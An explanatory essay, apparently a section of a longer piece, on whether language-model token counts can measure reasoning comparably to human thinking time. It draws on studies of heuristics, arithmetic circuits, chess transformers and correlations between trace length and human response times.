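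Counting tokens as well as correct answers would help when testing reasoning models. If a model wrote 300 tokens for a familiar question and 900 for an altered one of the same difficulty, memorised material probably saved it about 600 tokens. If it wrote the same number for both, it might still have memorised an answer and written out the steps anyway.

### Making the task equally new

People bring stored answers to a test too. Someone who multiplies 592 by 392 with the school method usually remembers that 9 × 2 is 18 rather than adding up nine twos. If we excluded everything a person retrieves, few of the 23 operations in that calculation would be left. Logan similarly describes people memorising basic arithmetic facts and then recasting harder problems so that they can solve them with those facts. It would therefore be unfair to exclude everything a model has stored but let a person use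 their times tables.

A fairer comparison would make the task equally new to both. Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to compute an answer and half a second to remember it, while a model needs 1 second to compute it and 0.2 to retrieve it. The speed ratio then depends on what each of them already knows:

| | Model computes (1 s) | Model retrieves (0.2 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person computes (10 s) | 10 | 50 |
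| Person retrieves (0.5 s) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The same person and the same model can give any of these four ratios. Only the ratios of 10 and 2.5 compare the same kind of work. A published test that the model has seen and the person hasn't would give 50. If the person had practised the questions and the model hadn't seen them, the person would appear twice as fast.

Even a new question may resemble thousands the model has seen, so invented rules would come closer to making a task equally new to the person and the model. Experimenters could use alphabet arithmetic with the letters in a shuffled order, or word problems with redefined operators. They could give both the same page of rules and time their first attempts, which would mostly compare computation. They could then let both practise the same questions and time them again to compare retrieval. They should report the two ratios separately,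 because averaging them would again mix computation with retrieval.

Even an invented rule may be more familiar to a model than to a person. A model trained on a lot of computer code has often encountered redefined operators, which most people have never seen. Both people and models can also still use general rules of thumb to answer questions that are new to them.

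## Should quick rules of thumb count as reasoning?

A heuristic is a quick rule that often gives the right answer without the full computation. Unlike a stored answer, which fits only one question, it can be applied to questions that nobody has asked before. A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

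Someone could remember the 5 cents from a book, write down an equation and solve it, or follow the rule of subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. In a new puzzle, a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.60 together, and the racket costs $2 more than the shuttlecock. The remembered answer no longer works, but the equation and the rule both give the correct answer of 30 cents. The tempting rule of subtracting without halving is just as easy to apply, but it gives 60 cents. Heuristics work on more problems than stored answers do, but unlike a full calculation, they aren't guaranteed to be right.

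### People and models on trick questions

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 new puzzles to people and to ten OpenAI models. A third were versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Another third involved work done in parallel. For example, if two machines make two widgets in two minutes, five machines need two minutes, not five, to make five widgets. The rest involved doubling: if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, it half-fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

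| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps, which GPT-3 did not, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the improvement. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still got 88% right, compared with 95% when it was free to explain. If an explanation takes 100 tokens and a bare answer takes 4, the model finished 25 times sooner when it didn't explain.

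Hagendorff and colleagues compare these quick answers to the intuition that people develop from seeing similar problems. To test the idea, they gave GPT-3 up to 30 solved bat-and-ball puzzles before each new one. With all 30, it got 78% of the new ones right, up from zero. The prices differed, so it couldn't have copied the answers and must have picked up something like the halving rule. But the puzzles were very uniform, and the researchers accept that some models' training data may have included enough of them for the models to answer from memory.

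These models are now three years old, and later research gives reason to doubt that the 96% meant models had stopped using quick rules. Prystawski and Goodman's *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* cites a 2024 finding that language models, like people, tend to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. It also cites evidence that writing out steps makes models worse at some tasks on which deliberate thinking makes people worse. ChatGPT-4 had better rules for these particular puzzles.

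### Arithmetic without a procedure

A person who works out 226 − 68 on paper goes through three columns and borrows twice. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar procedure inside four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, and didn't find one.

They first had to find the parts of the network that do arithmetic. They gave a model one problem, replaced the output of a single part with its output from a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A large change meant the part mattered. In the smaller Llama 3 model, this narrowed the search to about 200 artificial neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there.

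The researchers then plotted which problems activated each neuron. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Many neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. As a simplified example, suppose four rules raise the scores of results between 150 and 180, even results, results ending in 8, and results between 155 and 165. Many numbers fit one or two of these rules, but only 158 fits all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

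To check that the rules cause the right answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems where the rule applied because other rules also favoured the right answer. When the researchers switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further.

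The rules also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was a little weaker. Right and wrong answers both take a single forward pass, so a mistake can't be detected from the time taken.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. Anthropic's researchers found the paths by identifying patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and tracing how those patterns influence one another. They say the method captures only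 a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. So if we counted the steps in its explanation, we would be counting steps the model probably never took.

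The rules are no easier to count. The smaller Llama model's answer to 226 − 68 could count as one step (a forward pass), 16 steps (one for each layer involved) or 3,200 steps (one for each important neuron). None of these counts is comparable to the person's three columns, because the rules within a layer act at the same time and none depends on first borrowing a digit.

Neither study settles how models add. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises another account, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix. That research included GPT-J, one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues examined. The helix account and Nikankin and colleagues' account could both be right, since the first describes how a model represents numbers and the second describes which neurons act on them. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read each number as a single token,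 and they note that a model that reads digit by digit might work differently.

Rules of thumb have limits. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports that models trained in the standard way correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. The researchers attribute this to standard training not teaching the models to store intermediate results and use them later, which long multiplication requires.

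### Chess at a glance

Strong chess players often see a good move almost at once. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that they can do this because experts store "chunks" in long-term memory. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes these as groups of pieces that often occur together, along with typical moves and judgements of who is better. A chunk is a heuristic in the sense used here because the same group of pieces can appear in a position the player has never seen.

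If chess players choose moves mainly by recognition, having less time to calculate shouldn't change who wins very much. The psychologist Bruce Burns tested this in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) using results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the usual time.

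That is strong evidence that fast processes matter, but it concerns how players rank against each other, not how good their moves are. Everyone could play worse in blitz without the ranking changing, and Russek and colleagues cite several studies in which both experts and novices made better moves with more time. People who recognise patterns well may also be good at calculating, so blitz results would predict slow-chess results even if calculation decided the slow games.

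With a machine, researchers can remove the calculation entirely. Chess programs normally search by examining possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play without searching. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which the transformer learned to predict. When playing, it rates each of the 30 or so legal moves and chooses the highest-rated one.

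The largest version reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish its occasional blunders more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When the transformer's five best moves all looked certain to win, Stockfish chose the move, because the transformer on its own sometimes switched between different ways of winning without settling on one.

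Memorised positions can't explain this strength, because the transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. A newer network, BT4 from the Leela Chess Zero project, can choose a move with a single forward pass through 15 layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to nil, though five games against one person is a small test.

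Programs that reason in words play chess much worse than BT4. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. If we measured reasoning by counting written steps, we would credit a language model with far more reasoning than BT4, even though BT4 would find the better move.

### Paying for speed in advance

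The transformer's quick moves depend on a lot of earlier computing. Stockfish's evaluations would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, if run one at a time. At 50 milliseconds for each of 30 legal moves, Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate a position. In those 8,864 days, it could have chosen about 510 million moves directly, enough to play one side in nearly 13 million games of 40 moves. The transformer would have to play that many games before it saved more of Stockfish's time than it used, even if training and running the transformer required no computing.

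Andy Jones measured the exchange more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much computation they used in training and in play. As long as there was still search to remove, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to reach the same strength. A program with 1 unit of training and 1,500 units of computation per game would then be about as strong as one with 10 units of training and 100 per game.

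The second Hex program would look 15 times faster on the same hardware, although it has merely done more of its work beforehand. If we wanted to include that work, we could spread it over all the answers it helps to produce:

$$\text{full time per answer} = \text{thinking time} + \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

The same formula applies to people. A chess player who practises for 10,000 hours and then plays 5,000 games of 40 moves has spent 36 million seconds practising for 200,000 moves, or 180 seconds per move. With practice included, a blitz move that takes five seconds at the board takes 185 seconds. But this figure falls with every further game, so the player's thinking would seem to speed up even if nothing about it changed. Models have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers train a model once and then run many copies of it.

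### Trading accuracy for speed

People can answer sooner by accepting more mistakes, as well as by practising. Prystawski and Goodman studied this with a puzzle that offers no tempting shortcut. Their participants saw five coloured lights in a chain. Each pair of neighbours either always matched or always differed, and participants learned these relationships one pair at a time. They then had to predict any light from any other. Half of the 162 participants had five seconds for each prediction, and the rest had no time limit.

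The researchers expected people under time pressure to do almost as well as the others on neighbouring lights but to fall to guessing on distant ones, because they would have no time to reason along the chain. Instead, accuracy fell for neighbours too, and the results looked as if people still worked along the chain but made more errors at each link. Because each light is either on or off, two errors cancel out. If *p* is the chance of an error at each link and *n* is the number of links, then

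$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 + (1 - 2p)^n}{2}$$

With a 10% chance of error per link, accuracy is 90% for one link and 70% for four. With a 25% chance, accuracy is 75% for one link and 53% for four, and the latter is barely better than guessing.

The median response took 3.5 seconds without the time limit and 2.5 seconds with it, so people answered about 1.4 times as fast, apparently without changing their method. Prystawski and Goodman point out that other explanations also fit. For example, people might have reasoned carefully until the time ran out.

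They found a similar trade-off in small eight-layer transformers trained on the same lights. A transformer's prediction normally comes from its last layer, but the researchers also took predictions from earlier layers, which took less computation per step. On average, earlier predictions were less accurate. Those from layer 4 resembled people's answers under time pressure, and those from layer 6 resembled their answers without it.

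Chess players make this trade on every move. Russek and colleagues analysed more than 12 million online games to see when players choose to think. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish rated best after the shallowest possible search with the one it rated best after a search 15 levels deep. If the deeper search found a much better move, extra thinking was very valuable in that position.

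Players did spend longer on such positions. In games with ten minutes per player, the average time for a move rose by about 6.7 seconds as the improvement in the chance of winning from a deeper search rose from zero to 40 percentage points. In one-minute games, it rose by only about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time somewhat more to the position, which suggests that knowing when to think is part of chess skill. So a player's time per move depends on the time limit and on how much further thought seems likely to help, as well as on how fast they can think.

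The trade-off is easiest to see in programs, where researchers can switch the search on and off. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between several programs and gave each an Elo rating, a measure of strength on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with 400 simulations per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
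| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |

The ratings without search are for the part of each program that proposes moves directly. In each simulation, the program explores one more line of play. Leela can choose a move after evaluating one position or several hundred, but the slower version should score about 96% against the faster one. Both versions are the same program on the same hardware, so how fast it plays chess depends on how well it has to play.

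Even fixing the thinking time doesn't settle whether quick rules of thumb count as reasoning. Stockfish got a rating of 2711 when it divided about 1.5 seconds equally among all legal moves, and 2935 when it could allocate 1.5 seconds freely.

Thinking speed is defined only at a given accuracy, for both whole tasks and single moves. A fair comparison can measure how long humans and machines take to reach the same accuracy, or how accurate they are in the same amount of time.

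### Does prepared skill count?

Even when accuracy is fixed, it is unclear whether a move that BT4 finds in one pass involves as much reasoning as the same move found by a long search. One could say that any route to a correct answer counts. A chess master who sees the winning move in a second by recognising a pattern has still solved the problem. It would also be hard to say what should remain after subtracting the heuristics. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, memorised rules accounted for most of the arithmetic, and switching off enough of them reduced one model's accuracy almost to zero.

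Ruoss and colleagues' results also support this view. Their transformer learned to approximate what a search would find in positions it had never seen, and they argue that large transformers can approximate algorithms rather than only recognising patterns. If so, the quick move contains the compressed result of a real computation.

The opposing view is that only work done at the time should count. The AI researcher François Chollet gives a reason for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. With enough training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so that skill is little guide to how the system will perform on a different one. By the same argument, much of the credit for the transformer's quick moves belongs to Stockfish's 24 years of searching.

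The two views disagree in practice only if prepared skill breaks down on unfamiliar problems. It sometimes does, as with four-digit multiplication, but chess is a less clear case. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a chess transformer on unfamiliar variants, including Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The transformer's skill seemed to collapse in online play, where it lost 63% of its Chess960 games, compared with 35% of its games of very fast standard chess.

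However, its opponents had an average rating of 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Adjusted for this using the usual Elo formula, the transformer's performance was about 1530 in standard chess and 1890 in Chess960. Each variant has its own players and ratings, so this doesn't show that the transformer played better in Chess960, but the lost games aren't evidence that its skill disappeared either. Chess960 keeps the rules for how pieces move, and many familiar patterns return after a few moves, so it may not be unfamiliar enough.

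Chollet's distinction also suggests measuring how much experience a solver needs before it becomes fast. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, GPT-3 needed two solved examples to get 92% of the machine puzzles right and seven to reach the same score on the doubling puzzles. Even after 30 examples, it got only 78% of the bat-and-ball puzzles right. An ordinary speed test would miss these differences, because GPT-3's answers were equally short for all three types of puzzle.

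Whether quick rules of thumb should count as reasoning depends on why speed is being measured. Someone who wants to know how quickly a model will process a thousand routine insurance claims should count every correct answer, however the model reaches it. The figure will be reliable as long as next month's claims resemble last month's. But to find out how quickly the same model could help with a disease doctors have never seen, they should test it on problems nobody has prepared it for and include the time it spends learning.

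## Do models write more when people take longer?

If a token count measures something like work, a model should write more on the problems that take people longer. Researchers can test this without knowing how people or models solve the problems. They give people and a reasoning model the same problems, time the people, count the tokens in the model's traces, and check whether the times and token counts are correlated.

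### Seven kinds of problem

The best-known check is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in November 2025. The published version covers seven kinds of reasoning, up from four in an earlier version. The researchers mainly used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and repeated the analysis with five other open models.

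The researchers recorded people's response times to the millisecond, but they didn't time the models. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning it does. The same reasoning trace takes less time to generate on a faster chip, so they counted tokens instead. This suited their purpose, but comparing response times with token counts can't show whether people or models are faster.

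Hu and Wang, who later reused six of the seven tasks, give the number of problems and people for each:

| Task | What the solver does | Problems | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, in digits or in words | Works out the result | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | Judges what follows from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
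| Relational reasoning | Infers one relation from others, such as who is tallest | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in a short story | 144 | 58 |

The seventh task comes from the ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

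For R1, the correlation between tokens and response times averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks.

### Why 0.57 and 0.97 differ

The figure of 0.57 concerns single problems, for example whether the model writes more on the harder of two syllogisms. The researchers calculated a correlation for each task, with one point per problem, and averaged the results. A correlation of 0.57 means that the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The tasks differ a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, puts their correlations between 0.34 and 0.89. (*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* quotes 0.27 for relational reasoning, which is outside that range, so the two papers may be citing different versions of the analysis.)

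To get the figure of 0.97, the researchers averaged the problems within each of the seven tasks and compared the averages. An invented example shows how much this figure can differ from the correlation within a task. Suppose three sums take people 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and a model writes 200, 180 and 190 tokens on them. Three grid puzzles take people 100, 120 and 140 seconds, and the model writes 9,000, 8,000 and 8,500 tokens. Within each task the correlation is −0.5, so the model tends to write less on the problems that take people longer. But the averages are 5 seconds and 190 tokens for sums and 120 seconds and 8,500 tokens for grids, which looks like excellent agreement.

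R1's correlations within tasks were positive, so it did better than this imaginary model. But averaging still helps explain the higher figure, because it cancels out much of the noise from distracted participants and unusually wordy traces. The tasks also differ far more from one another than the problems within a task do, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to see.

Seven points are very few, however. If we treated the tasks as a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.97 would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. The tasks weren't chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

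The lower figure matters more here because a unit of reasoning has to distinguish between two problems of the same kind. A model could get a high correlation across tasks simply by writing little about sums and a lot about grids.

### Long traces for 2 + 2

In 2026, PNAS published three letters disputing what these correlations mean, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each of them.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the argument assumes a causal link. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI reasoning model that can be set to low, medium or high effort. According to Hu and Wang's summary, changing the setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for trivial problems such as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that it may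 have learned how much text usually goes with each type of problem, rather than working longer when it needs to.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and rises with a problem's complexity. On this view, the model writes a trace of some minimum length even for 2 + 2, and writes more as problems get harder. Sternberg's line for human memory also has a minimum, the 397 milliseconds that don't depend on the length of the list.

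A fixed minimum number of tokens per problem can leave the correlation with people's times intact, but it distorts comparisons between totals. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens on every problem, plus 10 for each digit it has to work out. Working out 10 digits takes 200 tokens and working out 20 takes 300, so twice the work looks like only 1.5 times as much.

The reply also compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of arithmetic, and Hu and Wang repeated this with GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. They compared addition to subtraction, problems without carrying to problems with it, two numbers to three, and one digit to two. They tested both models on problems in digits and in words, at all three effort levels. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

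The 48 results are closer to 16 separate ones, because the same problems appear at every effort level and the traces hardly changed between levels. Problems with more numbers or digits also contain more text to copy into the trace. Carrying is a cleaner test, because 27 + 14 requires a carry but is as long as 23 + 14, which doesn't.

People were reliably slower when they had to carry in problems written in digits, but not in problems written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more when it had to carry in digits. For the two models together, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence against the idea that the models follow a crude template, since writing more when a sum needs a carry is close to writing more when it is harder.

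### Turning up the effort

In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the match between models and people. They gave both GPT-OSS models six tasks at each of the three levels, leaving out the grid puzzles because other researchers argue that these depend more on vision than on reasoning in words. The match might improve steadily with effort, be best at the medium level, or stay the same if training determines how much the models write.

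The match between how much models write and how long people take hardly changed across effort levels. The average correlation within tasks, on a scale statisticians use for averaging correlations, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. The correlation across tasks stayed at about 0.89, but with only six points, its 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99.

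Hu and Wang also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The values of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the results were about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference as if it does. By convention, a ratio below 3 is inconclusive.

A bigger problem is that the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and even on tasks with longer traces the differences were small. Hu and Wang themselves say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change trace length.

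They suggest that the model learns during training how much to write on each problem, and that the setting only limits the total. This would also explain why Vankov and colleagues saw so little effect on accuracy, since a limit that the model never reaches can't change its answers. The limit may matter more on harder problems. In the study of abductive reasoning, higher effort led to more correct answers on the hardest third of the problems.

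Training seems to matter much more than the setting. Hu and other colleagues studied distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate the traces of a larger "teacher". The teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning, and their token counts had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's times, compared with 0.34 for the students. The students still wrote long traces, but their token counts accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's times, compared with about 41% for the teachers.

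This supports both sides of the dispute. The teachers matched people better than their students did, so the teachers' traces probably reflect more than a learned style. But the students show that a model can copy the style without learning when a problem needs more thought. Traces of the same length from a student and its teacher may therefore look alike but indicate different things about how much thought the problem needs.

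### Does the trace do the work?

Yueqing Hu, who later ran the effort test with Wang, raised a different objection in the second letter. A trace might be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next words without describing the computation behind them. If so, its length would not show how much computation the answer needed.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments by Weiyan Shi and others in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had minimal causal impact on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. In research from 2024, meaningless filler tokens could replace a written chain of reasoning on some tasks, which suggests that the extra forward passes sometimes matter more than the words.

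De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of traces can track how long people think even if the traces aren't faithful. People's accounts of their own thoughts don't reliably show how they think either. De Varda also told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't take place in language.

This is a good defence of the correlation, but it doesn't make tokens a good unit of reasoning. If 30% of the tokens on one problem do nothing and 60% on another, two traces of 1,000 tokens contain 700 and 400 useful ones. One could correct for the useless share if it were the same for every problem, but nobody has shown that it is.

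*Critical Thinking* (2025) offers some support for a link between length and work. The trace length at which a model was most likely to answer correctly increased with the number of successive changes the model had to track, but didn't depend on how many states were possible. For the cups in an earlier section, more shuffles would call for a longer trace, but more possible orders would not. Trace length therefore seems related to the number of serial steps, at least in problems where the steps are well defined.

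The third letter, by Marin Dujmović, argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, but we couldn't learn how wings or engines work by timing the trips. De Varda and colleagues accepted that their results don't show a shared mechanism, and claimed only that people and models allocate their effort in similar ways and that this needs explaining. To explain it, Davidson suggests that systems that differ internally can still allocate effort similarly if each adapts to the same task.

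That answer seems right, but it weakens the case for a common unit of reasoning. Distance works as a common unit for a bird and a car because we can measure it without watching either of them travel. For reasoning, we have only how long people take and how much models write, and a correlation between the two doesn't measure how much reasoning either did.

### Stories, hate speech and invented words

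*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a September 2026 paper by other researchers, makes the comparison on a new task, choosing the best explanation of an event. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the better one. A model might recognise a difficult syllogism by its form and write more without doing more work, but these stories don't have a form that reveals how hard they are.

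Each of the 120 participants solved 40 of the 160 problems, and seven reasoning models solved all of them. To allow for reading time, the analysis used each problem's length to predict response time and number of tokens, then correlated the variation that length didn't predict. The correlations for the reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which the study classed as a non-reasoning model but prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't certain that reasoning models match people better than other capable models do.

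People's times are also noisy, which limits how well any model can predict them. GPT-OSS-120B matched them most closely, accounting for about 35% of the predictable variation.

Models' traces are noisy too. In the main analysis, each model always produced the most probable next token, which sometimes left it stuck in a loop. When GPT-OSS-20B instead picked tokens with some randomness, and the study averaged its token counts over 25 runs, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A single trace can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model usually writes on a problem. Too much randomness reduced the correlation to 0.22.

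Davidson's study extends the comparison to decisions with no agreed right answer. Its 1,854 participants saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies. Davidson could therefore set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from how long people took.

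Participants took 31% longer when both posts contained the same type of language, and six reasoning models wrote 51% to 306% more. The summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were identical, so at least some of the extra text was about the details that made the choice harder.

For single decisions, tokens and response times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of types of offensive language, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They were still 0.72 to 0.88 when pairs of the same type were excluded. With about 27,000 decisions and 28 combinations, each average covers nearly a thousand decisions, which removes most of the differences between individual people. The gap between de Varda's two figures therefore also appears within a single task.

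The speed ratio can change with difficulty even when the correlation is above 0.9. Suppose a model writes at a constant rate and is 10 times as fast as people when the posts contain different types of language. When the posts contain the same type, it would be 8.7 times as fast if it wrote 51% more and 3.2 times as fast if it wrote 306% more.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no general match between how much models wrote and how long people took to judge invented words that look Italian. In one version of the experiment, participants chose which of two invented words seemed closer in meaning to a real one, such as *enfi* or *mavinchi* for *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"). In the other, they compared one invented word with two real ones. Each version had 50 items and 60 participants.

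R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini did both versions with two sets of instructions, which gave eight correlations between the number of tokens the models wrote and people's response times. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was statistically reliable. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if there were no relationship.

With 50 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to count as reliable, so this experiment would usually miss a weaker one. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Across three runs, o4-mini gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of items, depending on the version and instructions, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin.

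Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenisers may hide the clues that people use. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which keeps an Italian ending that means "small", but it splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which is a useful clue. If tokenisation hides what makes an item easy for people, we shouldn't expect the length of a model's trace to follow their response times.

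### Giving up and carrying on

These correlations mostly compare different problems, so they are less informative about what happens when someone gets stuck. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which used exam questions on oral surgery, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. This may be because harder questions take longer and cause more mistakes. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of getting stuck, we need to compare successful and failed attempts at the same question.

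In the data that de Varda and colleagues released, people's successful attempts at a grid puzzle lasted about a quarter longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas models' failed traces were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. The intuitive reasoning task shows the same contrast.

One explanation is that people give up when they see little hope of progress, while models keep writing. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald described a rule for when further thought is worthwhile. In a simple form, a thinker should continue as long as

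$$\text{expected improvement from one more step} > \text{cost of that step}$$

Suppose a person thinks another minute would raise their chance of solving a puzzle from 40% to 45%. If they value that minute more than the extra five percentage points, they should stop. A model whose training rewarded correct answers regardless of length would have no such reason to stop. It might also overestimate how much another step will help. Either could lead it to reason at length and still answer wrongly, and we can't tell which from token counts alone.

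The failed traces also contained more expressions of doubt than successful traces of similar length on the grid puzzles, and they were more repetitive on relational reasoning.

The contrast between people and models calls for caution. The data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is partly between one model's failure and another's success. If wordier models also fail more often, that could explain some of the difference, though people and models still differ when the analysis allows for differences between models. The human data don't identify participants, so the human pattern may arise because more persistent people both take longer and succeed more often. The contrast also doesn't appear in relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer for people and for models when analysed separately.

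The number of tokens a model writes may not reflect how much useful reasoning it does, which is a serious problem for using tokens to measure work. A model that keeps repeating the same steps writes more tokens even if it gets no closer to an answer. Similarly, a person who gives up early records a short time, however much work the puzzle required.

Failures also affect the averages behind the correlation of 0.97. In the released data, R1 failed 237 of 298 grid puzzles. If the high average token count for that task includes the failed attempts, it comes mostly from traces that didn't lead to a solution.

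The speed ratio also depends on whether we compare successful or failed attempts. If a model writes at a constant rate, it looks 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast relative to people when we compare successes at the same grid puzzle as when we compare failures, depending on the method of analysis. Comparing only successes holds quality fixed, but it leaves out the time people and models spend on failed attempts.

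Hu's letter recommended varying the length of traces and measuring accuracy, which could show how much of a long trace is useful. For example, researchers could randomly limit a model to 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 tokens on the same problem and run it many times at each limit. If it solved the problem 40%, 60% and 61% of the time, the first increase in the limit would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and the second, though larger, by only one. The long failures might still be worthwhile if the model can't predict which attempts will succeed.

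## How can tokens be converted into human thinking time?

Models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, but even a perfect correlation would not determine how many tokens correspond to a second of human thinking. Suppose three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds. One model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them, and another writes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Both sets of token counts correlate perfectly with the human times. But if both models write 100 tokens a second, the first takes half as long as people do, and the second takes five times as long.

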